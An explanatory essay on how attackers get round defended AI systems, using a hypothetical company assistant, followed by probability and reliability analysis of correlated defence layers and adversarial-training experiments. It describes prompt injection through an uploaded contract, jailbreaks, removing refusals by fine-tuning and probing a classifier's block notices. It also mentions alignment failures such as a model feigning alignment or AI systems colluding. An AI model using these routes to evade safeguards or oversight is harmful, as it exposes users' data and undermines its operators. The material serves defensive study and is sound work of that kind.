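# Attacks on hardened AI systems through their undefended components

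## The parts of a defended AI system and the routes through them

An AI product consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The software prepares the model's input, screens out harmful requests, carries out the model's instructions and shows the result. Attackers try to make such products write dangerous text, leak private data or take actions the owner never allowed. Developers defend against this by training the model to refuse and by adding filters, and they test both against the attacks they know. Those tests cover only some inputs and some stages of processing, so an attacker may use an untested input or stage, or exploit the filter itself.

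Machine learning researchers have mostly studied single models, while computer security researchers study whole systems. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argued for studying whole systems, after they had examined deployed systems at Microsoft with full access. These systems had millions of users. The flaws they found were often in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

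### One request to a company assistant

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that runs on a large language model. The model is a program that has learned to continue text from a large body of writing, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. The assistant reads documents that staff upload, displays formatted replies, and calls tools to search the firm's files, open web pages and send email. An employee uploads a supplier's contract and asks the assistant to summarize it and email a copy of the summary to the supplier.

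The file first reaches a preprocessor, which extracts the plain text and splits it into the units the model works on. The employee's typed message goes to an input classifier. This is a guard classifier, a separate model that scores how harmful a text is, and it blocks any message that scores above a threshold. The firm's engineers installed it to catch misbehaving staff, so it checks the message but not the contract.

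The model then receives the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the message and the contract as one long text. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, so the model is one of the defences. Here it produces a summary and a command to send an email. The command goes to a tool gate, which checks whether the assistant may email that address and whether the employee must approve first. The gate is part of the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds its permissions and approval rules.

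After the tool sends the email, the harness adds the tool's confirmation to the model's text, and the model continues from there. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same loop in AI agents generally, where the result of each action comes back as further input. So anything a tool fetches, such as a web page, reaches the model after the input classifier has run.

An output classifier, which is another guard, scores the finished reply. The display then turns the reply's markup into headings, links and images on the employee's screen. A link or an image can make a browser contact an outside server, so data can also leave the system through the display.

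The lowest layers are the serving software, which shares one model among many users' requests, and the hardware. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. One danger it lists is a side channel in the accelerator chip that runs the model, which could expose the data being analysed. A side channel leaks information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing, errors or filtering, rather than through its intended output.

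An attacker can also tamper with the model before it receives its first request, either through the training data, much of which the developer collected from the web, or through the fine-tuning interface, which the firm's engineers used to train the model further on examples they supplied. NIST cites research in which backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning or additional safety training.

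### Components, channels and routes

Each of these parts is a *component*, meaning anything in the deployed system, including its training data, that an attacker can influence or observe. Both the chip and the classifier are components. A *channel* is a way for an attacker's data to get in or for information to get out, such as the message box, the contract, the email tool or the response time. NIST sorts attackers by what they control, and the four capabilities it lists closely match the channels into the assistant.

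| Inward channel | Who can use it | NIST's name for the capability | First defence in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Any employee, or a thief with a login | Query access | Input classifier |
| Uploaded document or fetched web page | Whoever wrote the text | Resource control | The model's own training |
| Training data | Whoever can publish or edit the material | Training data control | Checks before training, if any |
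| Fine-tuning interface | An engineer, or someone with the engineer's account | Model control | Checks on the interface, if any |

A *route* is a complete path from an attacker's channel to a harmful result. Suppose the supplier is dishonest and its contract contains a hidden instruction to email the firm's price list to an outside address. The route runs from the contract through the preprocessor, the model and the tool gate to the outgoing email. A *layer* is a defence on a route, and the two layers on this route are the model's training and the tool gate. The input classifier runs on every request, but it isn't a layer here because the contract never passes through it. The output classifier isn't a layer either, because it scores the reply after the email has left.

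The supplier's trick is a *prompt injection*, in which a model reads content containing instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. (NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some attacks by the user.) In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might word a request to get the model to draft a threatening letter to a colleague, though its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Prompt injection arises partly from the design of language models. NIST notes that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels, and that a similar flaw underlies SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a website treats as data runs as a database command.

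### What a claim of robustness covers

*Hardening* means changing a component so that it resists a stated class of attacks. If the firm retrains its input classifier on a thousand known jailbreaks, it has hardened the classifier against jailbreaks of that sort. No one knows whether the classifier also resists other sorts until someone tests it on them.

The *threat model* is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues argued in *SoK* (2016) that a system's security is meaningful only relative to these goals and capabilities. They also described the places open to attack as a pipeline that runs from the collection of inputs, through processing and the model, to the action someone takes on the output. They included the training data as another point of entry. For the assistant, one threat model might assume a bored employee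 with an ordinary account and a hundred messages a day. Another might assume a supplier who writes one document and never sees a reply. The firm could stop every attack by the employee and still know almost nothing about how well its defenses would work against the supplier.

A system's threat model also has to include how one component's failure affects the next. Evtimov and colleagues observed models acting on the outputs of other models. When an early model failed to stop invalid input, the later models processed data outside the range for which they were valid. Their behaviour became undefined, which exposed information that could help an attacker search for a better input.

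An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or optimises against the defence in place. In the simplest case, the employee discovers that the input classifier reacts to certain words and avoids them. Papernot gives the example of a system that withholds its answer whenever the model's confidence is low. The attacker will probably learn to aim for inputs that clear the threshold, though the rule still makes the attack harder. A defender who commits to a design first makes the work easier for an attacker who moves second. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues noted that image classifier defences with high benchmark scores had repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks does not measure how well a defence withstands attackers who adapt to it.

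The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the attacker succeeds under a stated budget. These two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 200 harmful goals, or 10,000 in all. If 100 attempts succeed, spread across 80 goals, the rate is 1% by attempts and 40% by goals. The budget matters as much, since 50 more attempts per goal might add successes. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

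### Three ways round a defence

An attacker who meets a hardened component can attack it differently, avoid it, or use it.

An attacker can also target the same component with a different kind of attack. Suppose the firm has hardened the input classifier against harmful requests in plain English. An employee could put the same request into a form that the classifier wasn't trained on but the model still understands. The model's own refusals have the same weakness. NIST uses the term "mismatched generalization" for attacks that fall outside a model's safety training but within the much wider range of inputs it can understand.

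Papernot describes an older case from image recognition in which hardening a classifier misled its testers. Builders often train a classifier on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. This training can make the classifier's gradients (the slopes an attacker follows to find such inputs) uninformative, so the attack used in training stops working. But an attacker can still compute adversarial examples on another model and use them against the classifier, and in the case shown these did more damage than a direct attack. The training had made adversarial examples harder to find through the classifier's own gradients, and the builders could easily have mistaken this for resistance to adversarial examples in general.

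The dishonest supplier's contract does not pass through the input classifier, so improving the classifier would not stop this attack. An insider with access to the fine-tuning interface bypasses more of the defences. Further training can remove a model's refusals, an attack that NIST lists as "fine-tuning circumvention", and the employee then needs no clever wording to get past the model.

A less obvious route is through the defence itself. Suppose the assistant shows a notice whenever the input classifier blocks a message. The employee can then see which side of the threshold each wording falls on and revise it. Software can do this at scale. NIST describes attackers who use a good harm classifier's outputs as a reward signal to train one model to write jailbreaks for another. A firm that exposes its own classifier's outputs risks giving attackers that signal.

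The natural countermeasure is a lockout. Evtimov and colleagues recommended that systems stop responding after several bad inputs, because even attackers who knew the software and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt. That seems right against an attacker who needs many tries, but the lockout is another component that attackers can exploit. If the firm extended the classifier to uploads and suspended accounts after repeated alarms, a supplier could shut out the purchasing department by sending it contracts full of text that triggers the classifier.

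### Layers on one route, and other routes

An attack succeeds only if every layer on its route lets it through. Where several routes lead to the same harm, the attacker needs just one of them. In the price list example, an employee who wants the assistant to send the list outside the firm must get past the input classifier, the model's training and the tool gate. An attack through the supplier's contract has to get past only the model's training and the tool gate. If the firm buys a second input classifier, the employee's route gains a fourth layer but the contract's route still has two. The calculation for stacked layers therefore differs from the one for alternative routes, and a defender needs a list of the components before doing either.

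Using several layers so that one failure does not cause harm is called *defence in depth*. *Defense in Depth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it from the trench systems of the First World War to the Hanford plutonium works, apparently in 1958, and to civilian reactors in 1965. The *Swiss cheese model* grew from the nuclear version. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how the engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a pub napkin in 1987, the psychologist James Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee later proposed the cheese.

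The famous version of the Swiss cheese model, in Reason's *Human error* (2000), is about hospitals. Each defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Perneger (2005) noted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model stresses randomness rather than deliberate action. This suits medical mishaps, but an attacker looks for the holes, remembers where they were, and can also bypass the defences entirely. The International Atomic Energy Agency's security definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, fits the assistant better because it describes layers that adversaries must "overcome or circumvent". Even without an attacker, the holes need not be independent. According to the US health-care research agency AHRQ, hospital barriers often share a failure mode, which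 makes their holes line up more often than chance would predict.

Layered defences can still be useful. Papernot thought defence in depth across the whole system was likely to be relevant wherever builders find it hard to establish which parts they must be able to trust. Evtimov and colleagues argued for layers because perfect security is usually out of reach, but enough barriers can make an attack more effort than it is worth. However, the effort required depends on the easiest open route, which the firm may have spent nothing to defend.

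How much protection a real system gets from its layers is an empirical question, and each kind of evidence has limits. Probability theory can be used to work out what follows if layers fail independently, but not to establish that they do. A controlled experiment can link an attack's success to a specific change in one component, for the models and attackers tested. Directly measuring the joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that every layer on a route admits, comes closest to what a defender wants to know, though the result holds only for inputs like those in the sample. A mathematical proof covers every input, but only within its assumptions. Reports from deployed products establish that a route existed in practice, but they rarely yield a success rate because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed.

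## What probability and reliability theory say about stacked defences

The usual argument for stacking defences is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose the firm tests its assistant with 1,000 typed requests to send confidential files outside the company. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the tool gate approves every email, so only the input classifier and the model's own training can stop them. The classifier admits 100 of the requests, a miss rate of 10%. The model, tested alone on the same 1,000, also complies with 100. If it complies with 10 of the 100 requests that the classifier admitted, the joint miss rate is 1%, or 10% of 10%. A third layer as good as these would reduce it to 0.1%, so it seems that a developer could build a very strong system from mediocre parts.

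Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers miss independently, meaning that the model's miss rate is the same on requests the classifier admitted as on requests it blocked. Testing each layer alone can't establish this. The model might comply with 55 of the 100 requests that got past the classifier and with 45 of the other 900. Its overall miss rate would still be 10%, but the joint miss rate would be 5.5% rather than the 1% that multiplication gives.

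### The formula for two layers

If the first layer misses a share p1 of harmful inputs and the second a share p2, the exact joint miss rate is

joint miss = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same inputs.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each layer scores 1 when it misses an input and 0 when it catches one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the two layers' miss rates plus the covariance, which is ρ times the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which is 0.3 when p is 10%. With ρ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5%, and adding the 1% from the product of the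 miss rates gives 5.5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate, two layers that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate, two layers that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between layers raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual miss rates are low. A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the joint miss rate of two layers with 10% miss rates, but multiplies it by about eleven for two layers with 1% miss rates. A firm that improves both layers without fixing the weaknesses they share will therefore gain much less than the product of the two miss rates suggests.

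Correlation figures can also mislead when one layer is much better than the other. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 1%, and it reaches 1% when the correlation ρ is only about 0.30. The weaker layer is then useless, because it admits everything the stronger one admits. Someone who saw a correlation of 0.30 would probably assume the layers were fairly independent.

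### Why the same inputs defeat several layers

Reliability engineers have met this problem in machinery and ordinary software. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough. Suppose each pump fails to start 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1% of the time. But if 10% of operating conditions defeat every pump of that type and the rest defeat none, both fail 10% of the time and the second pump adds no protection. Most real cases fall between these two. If the first pump fails, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely to fail too.

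Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the same idea for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. Two versions picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

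joint failure = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written versions fail independently only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee thought this condition was unlikely to hold in most applications.

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant. Suppose that 200 of 1,100 harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that each layer has a 55% chance of missing each hard request but never misses an easy one. Each layer then misses 110 of the 1,100, or 10%. The two layers' misses are independent on any single request, but both layers still miss 55% of 55% of the hard requests, which is about 60, or 5.5% of the total. The variance of θ is 4.5%, which equals the correlation term in the earlier calculation.

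Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how far wrong a designer could go by assuming independence. They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution in which no version failed on about 99% of inputs and an average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A five-version system then failed about 100 times less often than a single version, whereas the improvement would have been more than 100,000 times if failures were independent. To get the failure rate below one in a billion, a designer would need seventeen versions rather than the five that would be enough under independence. These figures are for majority voting and don't carry over directly to a stack of filters, where an attack fails if any one layer catches it.

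In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against those of another, heavily tested program.

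The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Some of these shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the program compares numbers to limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Versions from different universities also failed together, so having the same teachers can't fully explain the shared faults.

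Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for all programmers, or that compilers and tests remove mistakes unique to one programmer and leave the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, a firm that tunes both its classifier and its model on the same list of known jailbreaks should be concerned, because each round of testing would help stop attacks on the list but miss those that neither layer had been trained or tested on.

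The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others. They also said it did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that every version comes from the same pool of programmers and methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller let each version come from a different method. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be smaller than the variance, and even negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two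 layers that each miss 10% would have a joint miss rate below 1%, and in the ideal case (ρ of about −0.11) it would be zero. Littlewood extended this result to hardware, though he thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice.

### Attackers who look for what layers share

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the models used for accidental failures in pumps and programs to systems under deliberate attack. They argued that probability still applies when attackers know what they are doing, because the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come and the attacker doesn't fully know the system. They conceded that the pattern of attacks changes after someone finds a hole, because intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it.

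This concession limits what a defender can learn from a joint miss rate. In the example with 1,100 requests, the rate was 5.5% because only 200 of the requests were hard. That figure is an average over the requests in the test, and an attacker can send a different mixture. An attacker who works out what the hard requests have in common, and sends only those, succeeds 30% of the time (55% of 55%), even though neither layer has become worse.

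Littlewood and Strigini's main example was intrusion detectors, which monitor computer systems for hostile activity. They pointed out that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Suppose the firm can afford two of three input classifiers, and tests all three on equal numbers of harmful requests in English and in other languages. The joint figures in the table assume that the classifiers miss requests independently within each language group.

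| Classifier | Misses in English | Misses in other languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| A and B together | 0.25% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| A and C together | 2% | 1.25% | 1.6% |

A firm that compared only the classifiers' individual averages would buy A and B. C is the worst of the three, but it catches most of what A misses, so A and C make the better pair. The difference is larger if the attacker can choose the language, in which case attacks succeed 7.5% of the time against A and B, and 2% against A and C.

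Detectors may also not be independent within each group. Littlewood and Strigini gave a more cautious limit that doesn't assume independence. For each type of attack, two detectors together miss no more than the better one misses alone. By this limit, A and C together miss at most 5% on average, and A and B at most 15%. To calculate either figure, the firm needs results for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of detectors often gave only averages.

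### A second route into the assistant

So far, the attacker could only type requests. Suppose typed requests get the assistant to send out the confidential files 5.5% of the time, but instructions hidden in an uploaded document, which the input classifier never checks, succeed 60% of the time.

An employee who can use either route will upload a document and succeed 60% of the time. That rate would stay the same even if the firm improved its classifier until it blocked every attack through chat.

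The firm may not notice this from its own records. If 90% of past attempts came by chat, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 11%. Improving the chat route to 1% would lower the overall rate to 6.9%, and the security team could truthfully report that it had cut successful attacks by more than a third. But that rate depends on how past attackers divided their attempts between the routes. Many of them may have used chat only because it was the obvious route, and they can switch much faster than the firm can retrain a classifier.

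In reliability terms, the layers on one route are redundant, while the routes themselves form a series system, which fails if any single part fails. The same equipment can be redundant against one threat and a series system against another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system, which are meant to keep the service running as long as one works. A fire at one site leaves 12 running. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces 13 times the work, but one who finds a defect common to all of them faces hardly any extra work. If a corrupted server can mislead all the others, the servers form a series system, and the attacker needs to break into only one of the 13.

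In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguished systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the highest individual effort, or the lowest, known as the weakest link. In the last case, the person with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and extra effort by the others is wasted. At the firm, this could be the team that runs document upload. If that team is responsible for convenience and another team is responsible for data leaks, the upload route may stay weak even if the classifier improves.

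Defenders often don't know which link is weakest, which makes it hard to follow the obvious advice to strengthen that link first. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modelled an attacker who repeatedly goes for the cheapest target and a defender who is unsure which target that will be. They found that the defender can reasonably invest little at first and then respond to attacks, since these reveal the weak points. Waiting makes more sense against small, repeated thefts than against a single leak of a firm's confidential files, because later repairs can't undo the leak.

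### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, this chance is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300.

Correlation between layers also does more harm when an attacker can try repeatedly. With a joint miss rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, compared with about 18 at 5.5%. A firm that limited repeated requests on the assumption that its layers were independent would have set the limits much too high.

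These figures also assume that attempts are independent. Suppose half of an attacker's possible goals succeed 2% of the time per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen goal now produce at least one success only about 43% of the time. Correlation between attempts at the same goal therefore helps the defender, unlike correlation between layers, which helps the attacker. Littlewood derived a matching result for a single component that engineers restore after each failure. A component that fails in one environment is more likely than average to fail in the next, because the first failure suggests that it is weak.

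Real attackers change their wording after each refusal and abandon goals that seem hopeless, so the 43% may be too low for a competent attacker. If attackers learn from their failures, the true figure could also exceed 63%.

### Layers built from the same materials

The two layers on the assistant's chat route are both language models or closely related systems. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's model to AI systems that write software and the AI systems that check it. Two such systems can share training data, a base model, a training procedure or the tools around them, any of which can make their errors coincide. Buying the second model from another vendor helps only partly, since vendors train on much of the same public text. For the faults it covers, a different kind of checker, such as a program that applies fixed rules, has less in common with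 the model.

Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failure. The article also makes the broader claim that AI systems from one source would fail together across building, defending and testing software, but Ghanem labels this a hypothesis. Researchers would also have to measure how strongly the failures of safeguards against misuse are correlated.

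Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same concern about alignment techniques, methods meant to keep an AI system from causing harm of its own accord. Developers increasingly describe these techniques as layers in a defence in depth. Dung and Mai begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

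No one could confirm the first number by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that when life-critical software must have an extremely low failure rate, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The assumption then has to rest on an argument about how the layers work, which Dung and Mai try to examine.

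Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current practice. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to train it further. The second replaces some or all of those judgements with another AI system's, guided by written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalization, uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. Dung and Mai conclude that all three could fail if a model pretended to be aligned during training, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it. Human feedback also breaks down once a model's abilities are far beyond those of the people judging it, while the other two methods could fail if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the system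 supervising it. Unlike the other two, human feedback isn't exposed to collusion between AI systems, because no second AI system takes part.

Other pairs looked more complementary. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, debate could catch a deceptive model that might fool representation engineering, while representation engineering isn't vulnerable to collusion between the debaters. Together the two techniques covered almost all of the seven conditions, but nobody has established that they can be combined. Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do, which is the reason for buying classifier C.

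The argument is plausible, but it establishes less than the formula requires. Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature, estimated no correlations, and call their analysis exploratory. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques can share such a condition and still fail on different occasions within it, just as the assistant's two layers each missed 55% of the hard requests but both missed only 30% of them. A list of shared conditions suggests where a correlation may arise, but not how large it is.

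### What correlated layers still add

A second layer helps whenever it stops attacks that the first admits, even if the two layers' failures are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, adding a second layer that also misses 10% of attacks lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, about what 1.26 independent layers would achieve. The firm gets much less protection than it expected, but the second layer still stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first.

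Older work also suggests that redundancy can help even when failures are correlated. In Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, a five-version system failed about 100 times less often than a single program, although independent failures would have made it far more reliable still. Reviewing experiments with multi-version software, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the combined systems were much more reliable on average than individual versions, despite the strong correlations.

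A stack of filters has an advantage over the voting systems in those experiments, because adding a filter can't raise the joint miss rate on its route, provided that the filter leaves the other layers unchanged and gives the attacker nothing new to exploit. In a voting system, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of the possible versions fail. Eckhardt and Lee found cases in which a larger voting system was worse than a single program.

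But filters have drawbacks. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, the expense of ownership and computing time. If each of two classifiers wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, the pair will block between 1% and 2%. The figure will be 2% if the classifiers never wrongly block the same request, so a pair that differs enough to catch more attacks may also wrongly block more requests from staff.

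For a given budget, Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each successive layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. In the company assistant, that would mean strengthening the tool gate, which the calculations so far have assumed stops nothing. If the firm made the gate check outgoing emails against a list of approved addresses, and this stopped 80% of the attempts that reach it by either route, typed attacks would succeed 1.1% of the time and uploaded ones 12%. An attacker who could choose either route would then succeed 12% of the time instead of 60%.

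## Experiments on robustness to one kind of attack and exposure to another

The calculations in the last section gave each layer a single miss rate, such as 10%, but a model can resist most attacks of one kind and fail against almost every attack of another. Researchers have measured this most carefully in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, because they can define a kind of attack on images exactly.

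### Adversarial training and the changes it covers

*Adversarial training* hardens a classifier by training it on attacks. The developer first chooses a *perturbation set*, S, which contains the changes an attacker may make to an image. For each training image x with correct label y, an attack program searches S for the change r that most increases the model's loss, a measure of its error. The developer adjusts the model to do better on the altered image, then repeats the process across the training data many times. The aim is a model f with the smallest possible value of

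average over all images of [largest loss(f(x + r), y) for any r in S]

Changes outside S don't appear in this formula, so the training gives the model no direct reason to resist them.

The table lists four common sets, with the budgets that *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used on MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

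| Perturbation set | What the budget limits | Budget | A change it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any one pixel | 0.3 | Every pixel becomes somewhat lighter or darker |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 2 | Four black pixels turn white |
| L1 | The sum of the sizes of all the changes | 10 | Ten black pixels turn white |
| Rotation and shift | Angle and distance | 30 degrees, 3 pixels | The whole digit tilts and moves |

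These sets overlap very little. An L∞ attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.3, for a total change of 235, far more than the L1 budget of 10. An L1 attacker can turn ten black pixels white, changing each by more than three times the L∞ budget. A model could therefore classify every image in one set correctly and misclassify nearly every image in another. Robustness to one set guarantees robustness to another only if the first set contains the second.

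### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh analysed a simple task in which no model can resist two of these sets at once, so training one model against every set cannot always work. The correct label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x0, which matches the label with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

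Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Each feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum averages +200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label about 98% of the time.

An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.04, can barely affect x0 but can shift the sum by 400, enough to reverse the sign of its average. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x0 from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on x0 therefore resists the L∞ attack but is vulnerable to the L1 attack, while the opposite is true of a classifier that relies on the sum.

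Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose x0 points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The true label could be +1 if an L∞ attack flipped the weak features, or −1 if an L1 attack flipped x0. The two attacks produce inputs with the same statistics, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a classifier's accuracies against these two attacks always add to 100%. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as if it gave one answer every time.

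They proved a similar conflict between L∞ changes and rotations or shifts. Here the features lie on a grid, and the attacker can move x0 to any of N positions. (Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.) After the move, a classifier that depends on x0 can't distinguish it from the weak features. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all N positions and adding up the other features, but then it is vulnerable to the L∞ attack. The average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so the conflict is almost complete when N is large.

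Tramèr and Boneh noted that this task is much simpler than classifying real data, so the theorem doesn't prove that real classifiers must face the same conflict. But where the conflict exists, more training data or computing power can't remove it.

### Results on handwritten digits and small photographs

Tramèr and Boneh then trained real networks, some against one perturbation set and some against several. For the combined training shown here, they used whichever attack was strongest on each image. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits that each network classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker can choose the most effective of the three attacks for each image.

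| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The network trained against L∞ attacks was about as vulnerable to L1 attacks as a network with no adversarial training. Networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks did fairly well against each other's attacks but failed completely against L∞. The network trained against all three did much better than the others when the attacker could choose among them, but it still got nearly half the digits wrong. Without a trade-off between the three kinds of robustness, a single network could have got 71.8% right.

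Part of the problem was that the L∞-trained network had learned to disregard most changes to pixel values below 0.3. This works well against L∞ attacks on MNIST, where most pixels are black and the attacker can raise them only to 0.3. An L1 attacker can push a few pixels past this threshold, but the network barely responds below it, so its gradients are uninformative, as in Papernot's example. A gradient-based L1 attack reduced the network's accuracy to 66.9%, while an attack that used only the network's decisions reduced it to 15.0%. The networks trained on all three sets had learned the same thresholds.

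Training on several kinds of attack worked better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A network trained on L∞ changes got 71.0% right against L∞ attacks, but only 8.7% when the attacker could also choose rotations or shifts. Training on both kinds raised the 8.7% to 65.7%. A network trained on L1 changes still got 53.4% right against L∞ attacks, which it had not trained on.

The results also fit the earlier point about inputs that defeat several layers. The CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ and L1 changes correctly classified 65.7% of images under L∞ attack and 62.5% under L1 attack. If the two outcomes were independent, it would have withstood both attacks on about 41% of images. It withstood both on 61.1%, because most images were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both.

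### Larger images and combined changes

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, also from 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues tested 32 attacks on larger photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The attacks were of five types: L∞, L2, L1, an attack on the values that JPEG compression works with, and elastic deformation, which warps a picture smoothly. Training against strong elastic deformation generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against every other type. L2 training transferred better, giving slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

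Kang and colleagues also found that comparisons between attack types depend on the strengths tested. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. Testing each type at a single strength, as in the MNIST experiments, can't rule out this distortion.

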